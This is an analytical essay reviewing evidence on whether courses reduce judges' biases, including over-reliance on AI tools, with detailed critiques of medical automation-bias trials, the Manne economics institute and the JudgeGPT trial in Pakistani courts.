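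In Minnesota the training may have taught something false. Participants took the Implicit Association Test (IAT) beforehand, and the share who gave a fully correct answer to a question about it fell from 47% to 29% afterwards. Several were confused about whether the test can diagnose an individual's bias, which it isn't reliable enough to do. Casey and colleagues suspect that taking the test made it seem more authoritative than it is. Any course that has judges test themselves for a bias runs this risk.

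North Dakota sent out a survey a few months later, which is the closest thing to evidence about behavior. Only 14 people replied. Most of them said they had tried to reduce the influence of bias, for instance by making "mental notes" on the bench or reviewing their reasons more carefully. These are self-reports from the most willing participants, about a bias that people cannot observe in themselves.

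Casey and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the short-term results of the courses. Their plan listed changes in decisions and smaller racial disparities in outcomes as later goals.

Later training was much larger, but the published results are of the same kind. The National Consortium on Racial and Ethnic Fairness in the Courts held 15 sessions for 1,470 judicial leaders in 2014, according to its *Implicit Bias Training*. Its *Implicit Bias Materials* reports that over 70% of participants found the training relevant to the courts and over 85% thought the trainers were well prepared.

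### Do changed attitudes change decisions?

Researchers outside the courts have measured attitudes more carefully. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, summarizes their work in *Effectiveness of Implicit Bias Trainings* and concludes that programs to reduce implicit bias have "limited effects".

The most encouraging result comes from a 2012 study by Patricia Devine and colleagues. About half of the participants took a 45-minute interactive session that treated prejudice as a habit and taught five ways to break it, such as taking another person's perspective or learning more about someone as an individual. Four and eight weeks later, trained participants showed less implicit bias and more concern about discrimination than untrained ones. But in a larger 2017 replication, the effects generally declined after two weeks.

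Calvin Lai and colleagues compared 17 short interventions. Eight reduced implicit preferences for white over black people, but none consistently reduced explicit bias. The most effective was a vivid story in which a white man attacks the participant and a black man comes to the rescue, which seems a poor fit for a judicial course. In a later reanalysis of related data from several campuses, average scores generally returned to their starting levels.

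None of these studies tested judges, and even a lasting change in IAT scores might not change rulings. Wistrich and Rachlinski call the direct link between the scores and decisions "too tenuous" to use the test for selecting judges. In their experiments, judges' scores did not predict how they treated black and white defendants when the case materials stated the defendant's race. The scores did predict small differences in severity when the researchers only hinted at race by first exposing judges to words associated with African Americans.

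They take the contrast as a sign that judges can control a bias when something puts them on guard, and Casey and colleagues cite the same research as grounds for hope. That research is probably the best evidence that awareness can affect judges' decisions. But the case itself put those judges on guard as they decided it, whereas a course has to produce the same alertness weeks or months later, in a case that contains no reminder.

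Many judges believe that training works. In July 2021 the National Judicial College, which runs courses for judges, asked its alumni whether judicial education can help rid courts of implicit bias. Of the 507 who answered, 341 (67%) said yes, 158 said no and 8 said maybe, as Giannetta, Cerfoglio and Miller report in *Eliminating Bias in the Courtroom?* (2024). Alumni who answer the college's surveys presumably think better of education than the average judge, so the share of all judges who would say yes is likely lower.

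Giannetta and colleagues sorted 447 of the judges' written comments and found that the most common view was support with reservations. In 88 comments, judges wrote that they must become aware of their own biases before they can reduce them. In 13, judges denied that implicit bias exists, and in eight, they said that it does not affect their own courtrooms. Several judges thought that training would help only colleagues who were already open to it, which would mean that voluntary courses mostly reach the judges who need them least.

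### The case for training

According to Giannetta and colleagues, critics call such training more symbolic than concrete because its effects are small relative to the problem. Defenders can accept most of the evidence above and still make a reasonable case for the training.

One argument for training is that it prepares judges to accept stronger measures. Wistrich and Rachlinski want courts to audit individual judges' decisions for patterns of bias, and Peluso Lopes agrees, provided that nobody uses the results for discipline. They hope an audit would make it harder for judges to assume that only their colleagues are biased. But audits need judges' cooperation, and judges who think they are already objective have little reason to give it. Devine's participants became more concerned about discrimination, which suggests that a course can build this kind of support, but it doesn't show whether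 judges would then vote for an audit or a new procedure. In addition to training, the Federal Judicial Center recommends lasting changes to the environment in which people make decisions.

Another argument is that courses fail because they are too general. Wistrich and Rachlinski think training should show each judge their own errors and that courts should repeat the training. They also recommend specific techniques, such as "consider the opposite", rather than reliance on good intentions. Before settling on a decision, the judge imagines a different outcome and explains what would justify it. People tend to stop looking for explanations once they have a plausible one, and this exercise makes them look for others. A judge who finds it difficult can ask a law clerk to play devil's advocate.

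Asking judges to consider the opposite addresses the mechanism that Englich describes. If a high number brings incriminating facts to mind, arguing for a low sentence should bring to mind facts that favor the defendant. The judge doesn't have to detect the bias or estimate its size. Wistrich and Rachlinski report that the technique has worked against anchoring, overconfidence and hindsight bias, and Peluso Lopes adds confirmation bias. The studies behind these claims appear to come from outside the courts, so it isn't clear how well the technique would work for judges, or whether they would keep using it when their dockets are crowded.

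A judge who sees a "high risk" score from an automated tool could list reasons this defendant would probably return to court. A judge given an automated draft ruling could write down the losing side's best argument and look for it in the file. Courses in error detection have people practice something similar. Teaching these exercises is more promising than teaching judges that automation bias exists.

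### From social bias to automation bias

The court programs dealt with race, and the anchoring experiments used lawyers' motions, television awards and dice. Expecting a course on automation bias to have similar results is an inference.

There are some grounds for teaching judges about their own biases. Anchoring is one way a risk score can mislead a judge, and it does not seem to require trust in the source. In another German experiment that Englich describes, experienced trial judges moved strongly towards a sentence proposed by a first-year computer science student. A judge who distrusts a tool may therefore still move towards its score.

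Judges know that a racist decision is shameful, and Wistrich and Rachlinski think that judges guard against biases of that kind more than against others. Following the court's official software carries no such stigma, so a lecture on over-reliance would have to create the motivation that judges already have to avoid racial bias.

The right amount of correction also differs. A defendant's race should have no influence on a sentence, but a tool's advice often should have some. In the invented example from the start, the tool was right in 90 of 100 cases and disagreed with the judge's own view in 26. Suppose a judge who always followed the tool takes a course, becomes more sceptical, and follows their own view in a random half of those disagreements. Over-reliance falls from 8 cases to 4, so the course looks like a success. But the judge also rejects correct advice in 9 cases, and right decisions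 drop from 90 to 85.

Automation bias may be easier to train away than other biases in one respect. It consists partly of not looking at other evidence, and a judge can correct that by reading the case file, without having to estimate how strong the bias is. Reading the file helps much more with generative AI than with risk scores, which a judge cannot disprove from the file.

To test a warning about automation bias directly, researchers would randomly assign judges to receive it or not, give them all the same advice with some deliberate errors, and count how often they accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. They would also need to retest the judges some weeks later, because the benefits of Devine's training generally declined after two weeks in the replication.

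## Courses in critical reasoning and AI literacy

A longer course can teach judges how to guard against misleading automated advice, which a warning alone leaves them to work out for themselves. It might explain how an AI system produces its answers and where it tends to go wrong, and then have judges practice on examples until checking the system's answers becomes routine.

A course in critical reasoning or AI literacy succeeds if judges get better at telling right advice from wrong. This is hard to show, because people who merely become more sceptical or more trusting can appear to have improved. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting an AI system's advice, which was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, a small difference.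 The most elaborate presentation raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%, but participants had not become better at spotting errors. They accepted more of both correct and wrong advice, which raises appropriate reliance when most advice is right. A good course would widen the gap between the two override rates.

### What a course for judges might contain

Gulyamov's proposal for Uzbekistan is a useful example because it goes beyond awareness. Uzbekistan is quickly bringing AI into its courts, and a decree provides for software that drafts judicial documents automatically, according to the Government of Uzbekistan's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Be Introduced into Judicial Activities*. Gulyamov wants a program at the country's new Academy of Justice to prepare judges before they depend on such systems.

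The program would have three stages. Judges would first learn about the risks of automation bias through ordinary bias-awareness training. They would then learn to evaluate an AI system's recommendations critically, presumably by working through a set that includes some wrong ones and explaining the errors. Finally, they would form stable habits for working with these systems. This last stage matters because a judge who can find an error in a classroom exercise may not look for one on a crowded court day.

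Gulyamov also identifies three psychological factors that affect judges' readiness: critical thinking, professional autonomy as a motive, and the ability to manage anxiety. Few discussions of automation bias mention anxiety, but it could plausibly lead a judge either to refuse a sound tool or to rely on a bad one to avoid responsibility.

Gulyamov built this training model from Uzbek legislation, a review of international research, and theories of decision-making and professional identity, without running a trial. Gulyamov hypothesizes that the training reduces automation bias, but none of these methods could test that.

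European law also encouraged courses of this kind. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organizations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff are AI-literate, with the skills and knowledge to use the systems in an informed way and recognize their risks. Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025) argues in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* that this duty covers most legal AI systems, whether or not the Act classes them as high-risk. But the EU's AI Office does not intend to set requirements for particular fields, so each court has to decide what its judges should know. Gültekin-Várkonyi offers a questionnaire to help organizations decide this.

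Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a course could correct specific misconceptions about language models, whose explanations of their own answers can be inconsistent or fail to reflect how they reached them. It could also replace benchmark scores, which mean little to most users, with plain summaries of how well a system performs on different tasks. A judge would probably find it more useful to know, for example, that a research tool often misses unpublished rulings than that it scored 85% on a test.

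### Doctors who had taken a course

The closest test of such a course comes from medicine. Researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, far more than any of the court programs on implicit bias provided. The training covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate output critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. Besides using their usual resources, they could also choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

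The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other half received error-free recommendations throughout. Examiners who did not know which group a doctor was in then graded the answers. As Akhtar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration, doctors earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, for listing findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top choice, and for sensible next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives these results:

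| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The averages understate the drop in the flawed cases. Both groups received sound advice on the other three patients, so nearly all of the drop probably came from the three cases with planted errors. If so, reasoning scores in those cases were about 28 points lower, and the accuracy of the top diagnosis was about 37 points lower. Some doctors never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

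The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice, but it does not show whether the training helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. These doctors lost 14 points on average. If untrained doctors would have lost 28, the course halved the damage, but if they would also have lost 14, it did nothing.

Another problem is that the researchers treat the whole loss as automation bias. They compared wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice, so some of the loss comes from lacking correct advice rather than from being misled. A doctor who spotted every planted error would still have had to find the right diagnosis alone, while doctors in the other group were given it.

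An earlier trial by the same group suggests that this part could be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers randomly assigned 60 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan to work with or without access to a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with access scored 71.4% and those without scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case.

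Doctors without AI scored about 28 points lower in the earlier trial. In the later one, doctors scored about 28 points lower in the cases where the AI was wrong. The comparison is rough because the doctors were different and the cases may have been too, but doctors given flawed advice may have done about as well as they would have with none. A third group that diagnosed the same patients unaided would have shown whether they did.

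The earlier trial also found signs that doctors relied too little on the language model. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who had access to it (95% interval 5.5 to 17.5). Those doctors must have rejected some good suggestions or asked questions that didn't bring out the model's best answers. A course that only taught them to be more suspicious of the model might have lowered their scores.

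The paper on that trial takes the large benefit of access as evidence that doctors need AI education. But here too, everyone was trained. By comparison, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors who had not taken the Pakistani course. Access to a language model barely changed their median scores, which were 76% with it and 74% without. Training could explain why the Pakistani doctors benefited so much more. But the doctors in Goh's trial also scored far higher without AI, so they had less room to improve. Only a trial that randomly assigns the training could separate the two explanations.

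The Pakistani group has since tested a behavioral nudge on 72 doctors, but those doctors had also already trained in AI, so that trial cannot fill the gap either.

### Newer trials of AI literacy teaching

A few studies from 2026 look at the teaching more directly, though none involved judges or lawyers. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. After using the chatbot, 65 students became more accurate, 26 became less accurate, and the accuracy of the other 94 did not change.

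The chatbot helped overall, especially the students who started out weakest. But 14% of the class got worse, even though they had just heard a lecture on the system's limitations. Both the students who improved and those who got worse reported being influenced by the chatbot more than students whose accuracy didn't change, so they seem to have noticed its influence without being able to tell whether it was good or bad. Since every student heard the lecture, the study can't show how many would have got worse without it.

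*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared pupils at one school who attended a short AI literacy workshop with pupils who did not. Two days later, those who had attended managed their use of a chatbot better on science problems. But attendance was determined by class schedules rather than at random. The study also did not directly measure over-reliance. Pupils had to decide whether to accept a suggested prompt, and the researchers checked whether they noticed that it left out information the chatbot needed. For a judge, this is closer to asking a research tool a good question than to catching a wrong answer.

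Knowing more about AI may not make people feel better able to resist it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. Afterwards they scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale, 55.2 against 51.4, with the largest gain in understanding data. But the groups showed no statistically significant difference on the two items about being persuaded by AI, scoring 5.53 against 5.42 for recognizing persuasion and 5.50 against 5.37 for dealing with its influence. Questionnaire answers may not match what people do, but these results are a reason not to evaluate a course for judges by a test of general AI knowledge.

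### Practicing with a machine that fails

Training can also let people experience the tool's mistakes. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this approach in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). In their experiment, 24 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by calling up readings from the system.

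The researchers told every student that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students. For the others, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had caught. All the students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

When the aid missed its first fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. Seeing the aid fail once helped the warned students more than the warning had, and when the aid missed a second fault, only 22% of them missed it, compared with 18% of the other group.

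But students who had learned that the alarm could stay silent when it shouldn't had not learned to doubt the diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In a companion experiment from the same laboratory, participants trained with false diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

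If judges learn in the same way, a course that has them hunt for invented citations may teach them to check citations but not to look for a precedent that the research tool left out. Judges would need practice with each kind of failure, preferably with the tool they will use, as in a trial of a tool called JudgeGPT in Pakistan's courts.

Checking did not always prevent mistakes, either. A fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had checked every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two ways this can happen. People may see the contradictory information and discount it, or they may look at it without taking it in. A judge could similarly open a case that a chatbot has cited, skim it with the chatbot's summary in mind, and fail to notice that it holds the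 opposite. Training would have to teach judges how to read a source as well as to open it.

It is not clear whether this kind of training reduces only over-reliance or all reliance. The 2008 experiment measured how much students checked and how often they missed the aid's errors, but not how often they rejected correct diagnoses. More checking is encouraging because it helps people separate right advice from wrong. But Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affect people's behavior towards it more strongly than good experiences do. A judge who has just watched a tool make several mistakes in a workshop might distrust it for longer than its record justifies. Exercises also have to include errors more often than real use does, or participants would rarely see one.

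Manzey and Raja Parasuraman concluded in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results fit that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, since 18% of the students still missed the first silent fault after practicing on that kind of failure. Still, a drop from 80% to 18% would be very welcome in a courtroom, although the experiment had only about a dozen students in each group.

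Ordinary experience with a tool may teach less than a planned exercise. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions. Judges would find this even harder, because a judge who wrongly detains someone on a tool's advice never learns of the mistake. By contrast, an experimenter told the Berlin students how well they had done.

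### Exercises with feedback

Feedback also seems to be what makes the more successful debiasing courses work. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared two ways of teaching people about common biases. Some participants watched an instructional video. Others played a computer game that put them in situations likely to trigger each bias, told them how they had done, and let them practice again. These are the average reductions in bias, as given by Medical Xpress (2016):

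| Biases taught | Training | Immediately | At least two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot, confirmation bias, fundamental attribution error | Game | 46% | 35% |
| | Video | 19% | 20% |
| Anchoring, projection, representativeness | Game | 32% | 24% |
| | Video | 25% | 19% |

Several of these biases matter for judges. The bias blind spot, the belief that one is less biased than other people, is common among judges. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, could lead a judge to look for evidence that supports a risk score they have just read. The reduction in anchoring contrasts with the earlier laboratory finding that a warning alone had no effect.

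Participants also improved on types of problem the training had not covered, which is more encouraging than the narrow learning in Berlin. Still, they were not judges, and they knew they were taking a test of bias, so they may have learned only how to pass such tests.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, tried to answer that objection. They gave business students the game about confirmation bias either before or after an unannounced case in a regular course, which asked them to decide whether a racing team should compete. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, the story and the potential winnings tempt people to race, but the data show that the engine will almost certainly fail. Students who had already played the game made better decisions and gave fewer arguments for racing.

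This is good evidence that a single session can affect a decision when nothing reminds people of the training. It is weaker evidence that the training made students more discerning, because the right answer was not to race, and students who had only become more cautious would also have done better. Ruling that out would have required giving some students a version in which the engine was sound and the team should have raced.

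The same gap affects what we can learn from these exercises about automated advice, because none of the biases in the games involved a machine. Training judges to resist an arbitrary number might also make them give a risk score less weight, possibly less than its accuracy justifies. But courts could adapt the format fairly easily. Judges would decide a series of invented cases with a tool's advice, some of it wrong, and learn after each one whether they had been right to accept it. For risk scores, the exercise could use old cases with known outcomes, but only those in which a judge released the defendant.

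### A course that changed judges' rulings

The best evidence that a course can affect what judges do on the bench comes from economics training. The Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges trained almost half of the US federal judiciary between 1976 and the late 1990s. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) found that judges who attended later used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences. Research on bias training, by contrast, might lead a reader to doubt that any course has such effects.

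The course lasted two weeks, and the organizers paid for the judges' stay at a beachside hotel. Much of the money came from pro-business foundations and corporations. Lecturers such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson taught topics including supply and demand, property rights, regulation and basic statistics. Judges appointed by both parties attended the course and praised it.

Ash and colleagues compared changes in each judge's decisions with changes in the decisions of judges on the same court who attended the course in other years. Comparing attendees with non-attendees would have been misleading because judges chose whether to apply. For much of the period, the course had more applicants than places and admitted judges in order of application, so the year a judge attended was partly a matter of luck. Courts also assign cases largely at random, so it is unlikely that attendees simply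 received different cases.

In appeals involving labor and environmental agencies, attendees became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against the agency. In criminal cases, they became about 6 points more likely to impose a prison sentence. The increase was about 8 points for non-drug crimes. For drug crimes it was smaller and not statistically significant, which fits the views of Friedman, who argued for legalizing drugs.

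These figures are less reliable than those from a randomized trial. In several versions of the analysis, attendees' votes on regulation had already begun shifting in the three years before the course, so Ash and colleagues can't rule out that some judges attended because their views were changing. They have a similar doubt about the sentencing results. The design also measures effects only in the first few years after attendance.

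Even so, the study is good evidence that judges can learn from a course. Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked the organizers for explaining regression analysis, but attendees' written opinions contained no more statistical language than before, and perhaps less. The judges seem to have learned economic concepts and the conclusions that often came with them, rather than how to test an economic claim.

Some evidence also suggests that judges' skill improved. Ash and colleagues cite research by Baye and Wright, who found that parties were less likely to appeal the antitrust decisions of judges with economics training. Those decisions may have been better, or only harder to attack. Someone who agrees with the economic approach could say that the rulings on regulation improved too. Whether the course educated the judges or just persuaded them depends partly on whether its ideas were right.

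An AI course could have the same double effect. If a company that sells legal software paid for it, judges might come away with a better opinion of such tools without getting better at spotting their mistakes. A course taught by fierce critics of the tools might do the opposite. The effect could also spread beyond what the course covers. The Manne curriculum included little criminal law, but sentences still changed. A workshop on chatbot hallucinations might therefore make judges warier of risk scores, which have nothing to do with hallucination.

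Judges' satisfaction and a varied list of speakers would offer little protection, since the Manne program had both. George Priest, who taught in it regularly, recalled that it confined its liberal economists to unfamiliar topics. A court could protect itself better by choosing and paying its own instructors, and by testing judges before and after the course on a mixture of right and wrong advice.

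## Training judges on a particular tool: the trial in Pakistan's courts

The largest test of AI training for judges took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe building an AI assistant called JudgeGPT, giving 1,377 trial judges access to it, and teaching most of them how to use it. The trained judges used it far more than the others did, and for somewhat safer tasks. But the researchers did not measure whether judges caught its mistakes, so the trial is much better evidence about how training changes the use of a tool than about over-reliance.

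### The tool and the courses

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Its courts had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024, mostly in the trial courts. Judges in the study decided about 115 cases a month on average. Before the study, only about a quarter of them were familiar with systems like ChatGPT.

JudgeGPT looks like an ordinary chatbot, but it searches Pakistani law before it answers. The software turns the judge's question into search terms, searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, and picks the ten passages that match best. A GPT-4 model from OpenAI then writes an answer with footnotes that link to the passages. Hidden instructions tell the model to "only cite cases given to you".

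This design makes citations quick to check. It protects less against omissions, because the search matches keywords and could miss a precedent on the same point that uses different words.

The trial had three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT |
| General-course | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

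Both courses consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with five assignments, quizzes and a final project. The general course covered legal research, machine learning and bias in AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT in a judge's work.

The JudgeGPT course taught judges what language models can and can't do, and showed them examples of helpful and problematic answers. Judges practiced legal research, summarizing and drafting with the tool. Throughout, the instructors told them to check the tool's answers against the source material.

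The course also recommended using the tool to improve a judge's own text or to summarize a document. It warned against asking open legal questions that aren't tied to a specific law or precedent, because models are especially likely to hallucinate the answers. Those answers are also harder to check. A judge can check grammar edits by comparing the two versions, but has to look up the law to check an answer about how long a party has to seek review of a ruling.

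The judges saw examples of bad answers, but Mehmood and colleagues do not describe any exercises in which the tool failed without warning, the kind of training that helped the engineering students in Berlin. Seeing an example of a bad answer is different from having to notice one while busy with something else.

The survey results suggest that the course did not teach judges to like JudgeGPT, which was a possibility because Ash helped build the tool and also gave the lectures. About three months after the courses, judges in both groups with access to the tool supported the use of AI in their work more than the control group did, by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. The increase was the same whichever course they had taken, so it seems to have come from having the tool.

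### How much judges used it

| Average per judge | Trained | General-course |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, whole study | 56 | 10 |
| Prompts, whole study | 212 | 25 |
| Logins in the first 40 weeks | nearly 60 | about 20 |
| Prompts in the first 40 weeks | over 200 | under 50 |

The figures for the whole study exaggerate the effect of training because many trained judges got JudgeGPT in March 2024, while the general-course group had to wait until February 2025. The 40-week figures are fairer because they compare equal periods. Over 40 weeks, trained judges logged in about three times as often as the general-course group and sent at least four times as many prompts. The general-course group's 40-week figures are higher than its whole-study figures, probably because they leave out judges who never logged in.

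Some of this AI use was coursework, because assignments in the JudgeGPT course required it and those in the general course did not. The team also promised to invite the most engaged 1% of judges to a symposium in Zurich, which gave all the judges a reason to appear active.

The groups also weren't fully comparable. According to the trial's registered plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the team randomized judges in two rounds. In February 2024 it split 979 volunteers into two groups that would take the JudgeGPT course at different times. In October it divided another 580 volunteers into 218 trained judges, 180 general-course judges and 182 controls. So most of the trained judges were never randomized against the other two groups. The later volunteers were less confident in their legal research and used online legal resources less, and might have used an AI assistant differently whatever course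 they took. Under the plan, the general-course group would see a warning inside JudgeGPT about hallucinations, which could have discouraged some of them from using it.

Limiting the comparison to the October volunteers weakens one of the trial's findings. Across the whole study, trained judges were 13 percentage points more likely than controls to say they used generative AI at least weekly (standard error 5 points). Among the October volunteers, the increase was 7.7 points for trained judges and 6.8 for the general-course group, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Mehmood and colleagues don't report logins and prompts for these judges separately. Still, a fourfold difference in prompts is probably too large to come entirely from differences between the groups.

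Mehmood told IEEE Spectrum, in *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), that untrained judges tended to use the tool for about a month and then stop. Use among trained judges also faded, but more slowly. In March 2025, 692 people used JudgeGPT and sent an average of 38 prompts each. In May 2026, 234 of the 1,531 account holders logged in and sent about 14 prompts each.

This is some evidence against growing dependence, as is the declining influence of risk scores in Virginia. But the judges may have switched to newer chatbots. In the follow-up survey, 55% of the control group, who had no access to JudgeGPT, said they used generative AI at least weekly.

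### What judges asked it to do

Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to sort the prompts by task. These are the average shares of a judge's conversations that involved each of the most common tasks, with examples based on real prompts. A conversation can involve more than one task.

| Task | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open legal question | 40% | Must a plaintiff appear in person to file a family suit? |
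| Improving text | 17% | Fix the grammar in this order |
| Generating text | 15% | Rewrite an order in light of a named precedent |
| Finding sources | 12% | Find a judgment about property whose location is disputed |
| Deciding a case | 8% | Two brothers dispute a family business: who should win? |
| Summarizing a document | 4% | Summarize this High Court order |

Compared with the general-course group, trained judges devoted a larger share of their use to improving text and summarizing, and a smaller share to open legal questions, as their training had recommended. This is better evidence than the court programs on implicit bias produced, because JudgeGPT's logs recorded what judges did at work.

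The shift was in the share of prompts, though, and trained judges sent many more prompts overall. If about 40% of their prompts were open legal questions, each trained judge asked roughly 85 such questions on average, while judges in the general-course group averaged 25 prompts of any kind. So the course probably led judges to use the tool more often for the task it had warned them about.

The logs also leave out judges' use of other chatbots. A judge who learned that JudgeGPT handles open questions badly might have stopped asking them, or might have asked ChatGPT instead. That would be worse, because ChatGPT doesn't have JudgeGPT's database of Pakistani law.

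The course also seems to rank tasks mainly by their risk of hallucination, which is only one way a tool can mislead a judge. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the passage that matters. One participating judge told IEEE Spectrum that instead of reading ten pages of a precedent, they now ask JudgeGPT for "the crux". That judge can no longer see what the summary left out. But the same judge has had at least 1,000 cases assigned to them for more than a decade, and without the tool might not have found time to consult the precedent at all.

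### Handing over the decision

The team also sorted prompts by how much of their work the judges handed to the tool. In nearly 60%, the judge only asked for information. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what the tool should produce. In another fifth, the judge delegated substantive work, such as assessing what the right decision was, working out the reasoning, or writing an order with little guidance. One judge, for example, asked whether an accused smuggler was entitled to bail.

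IEEE Spectrum reports that training lowered the proportion of such prompts. Mehmood and colleagues show the effect only in a chart, without giving the share for each group. They write that trained judges were more likely to make a decision themselves and ask the tool to carry it out.

Even if the proportion of prompts that delegated fell, the number almost certainly rose. Trained judges wrote about 98% of the prompts from the two groups with access, so the overall delegation rate of one fifth is close to their own rate. A fifth of their 212 prompts per judge is about 42, which is more than the 25 prompts per judge that the general-course group wrote in total. Over the first 40 weeks, the general-course group would have had to delegate in more than 80% of their prompts to match the trained judges.

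To see how both things can be true, suppose that judges in the general-course group delegated substantive work in 40% of their prompts and that the training halved this to 20%. The training would look successful by that measure, but each trained judge would have delegated substantive work 42 times, compared with 10 times for a judge in the general-course group.

The share shows whether judges learned to use the tool with more restraint, but the parties are affected by how often a machine does the judge's reasoning, and that went up.

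Delegation was still rare relative to the judges' workload. At 115 cases a month, a judge decides about 1,000 cases in 40 weeks. Forty delegating prompts would affect at most about 4% of them, and fewer if some of the prompts were homework or several concerned the same case. Judges also varied widely, with half delegating in no more than 12.5% of their conversations and at least one delegating in all of them.

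Judges who asked the tool for a decision did not necessarily adopt it. A judge might form a view first and then ask who should win, to see whether the tool disagrees, and that could be a sensible check. The classification can't show whether judges did this, because it used only their prompts and not the tool's answers or the final rulings.

In another respect, the classification probably understates how much judges handed over. Under its instructions to the language model, a judge who has done all the intellectual work is not delegating. The instructions include, as an example, a prompt stating that the defendant is acquitted and asking for a draft of the order. But that prompt contains no reasons, so the judge has chosen the outcome and left the tool to justify it. Judicial cognitive autonomy covers the justification too, so some of the prompts classified as not delegating should count as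 delegating. The shift that Mehmood and colleagues welcome, towards judges deciding and the tool implementing, could partly be a shift towards prompts like this.

### More cases resolved

Mehmood and colleagues' main finding is that courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. Court records give totals for each district, not for each judge, so the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and its course in March 2024. In the median district, that share was about 20%. The analysis implies that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024 than it would have with no trained judges, which is 6.3% of the average of about 29,200.

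On paper this estimate is very precise. Its standard error is only about 6.5% of its size. There are several reasons to trust it less than that suggests:

- **It rests on one year.** The latest available records were for 2024. The number of cases that Pakistan's courts closed swings wildly, from 1.8 million in 2022 to 3.3 million in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024, so districts could easily have diverged for other reasons.
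- **Volunteering wasn't random.** Chance determined which volunteers got the tool first, but not how many judges in each district volunteered. Districts with many eager judges may have been improving anyway, although the team found no significant differences between districts beforehand.
- **The comparison group got the tool too.** Another 492 judges took the JudgeGPT course in September and October 2024, and the analysis counts them as untrained.
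- **Some of the data look wrong.** The appendix lists the share of trained judges in a district as averaging 1.68 and reaching 48, though a share can't exceed 1. If those values went into the analysis, a few districts could be driving the result.

The effect stayed positive when the team left out each region in turn. It was also positive, but only borderline significant, when they used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of their share.

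The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each trained judge resolved about 38 extra cases a month, a third more than before, or about 460 a year. But trained judges sent only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, so each prompt would have had to lead to about two extra resolved cases. Judges could have reused a template or learned a faster way of writing, but it seems more likely that the estimate is too high. The team's claim that JudgeGPT saves about $38.50 for every dollar spent running it depends on the same estimate.

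Whatever the true effect is, this analysis can't show that training caused it, because the first judges got the tool and the course together and the general-course group didn't start until 2025. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without training. That is true of gains in judges' use of the tool, but nobody has measured it for resolved cases.

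### Appeals and the quality of rulings

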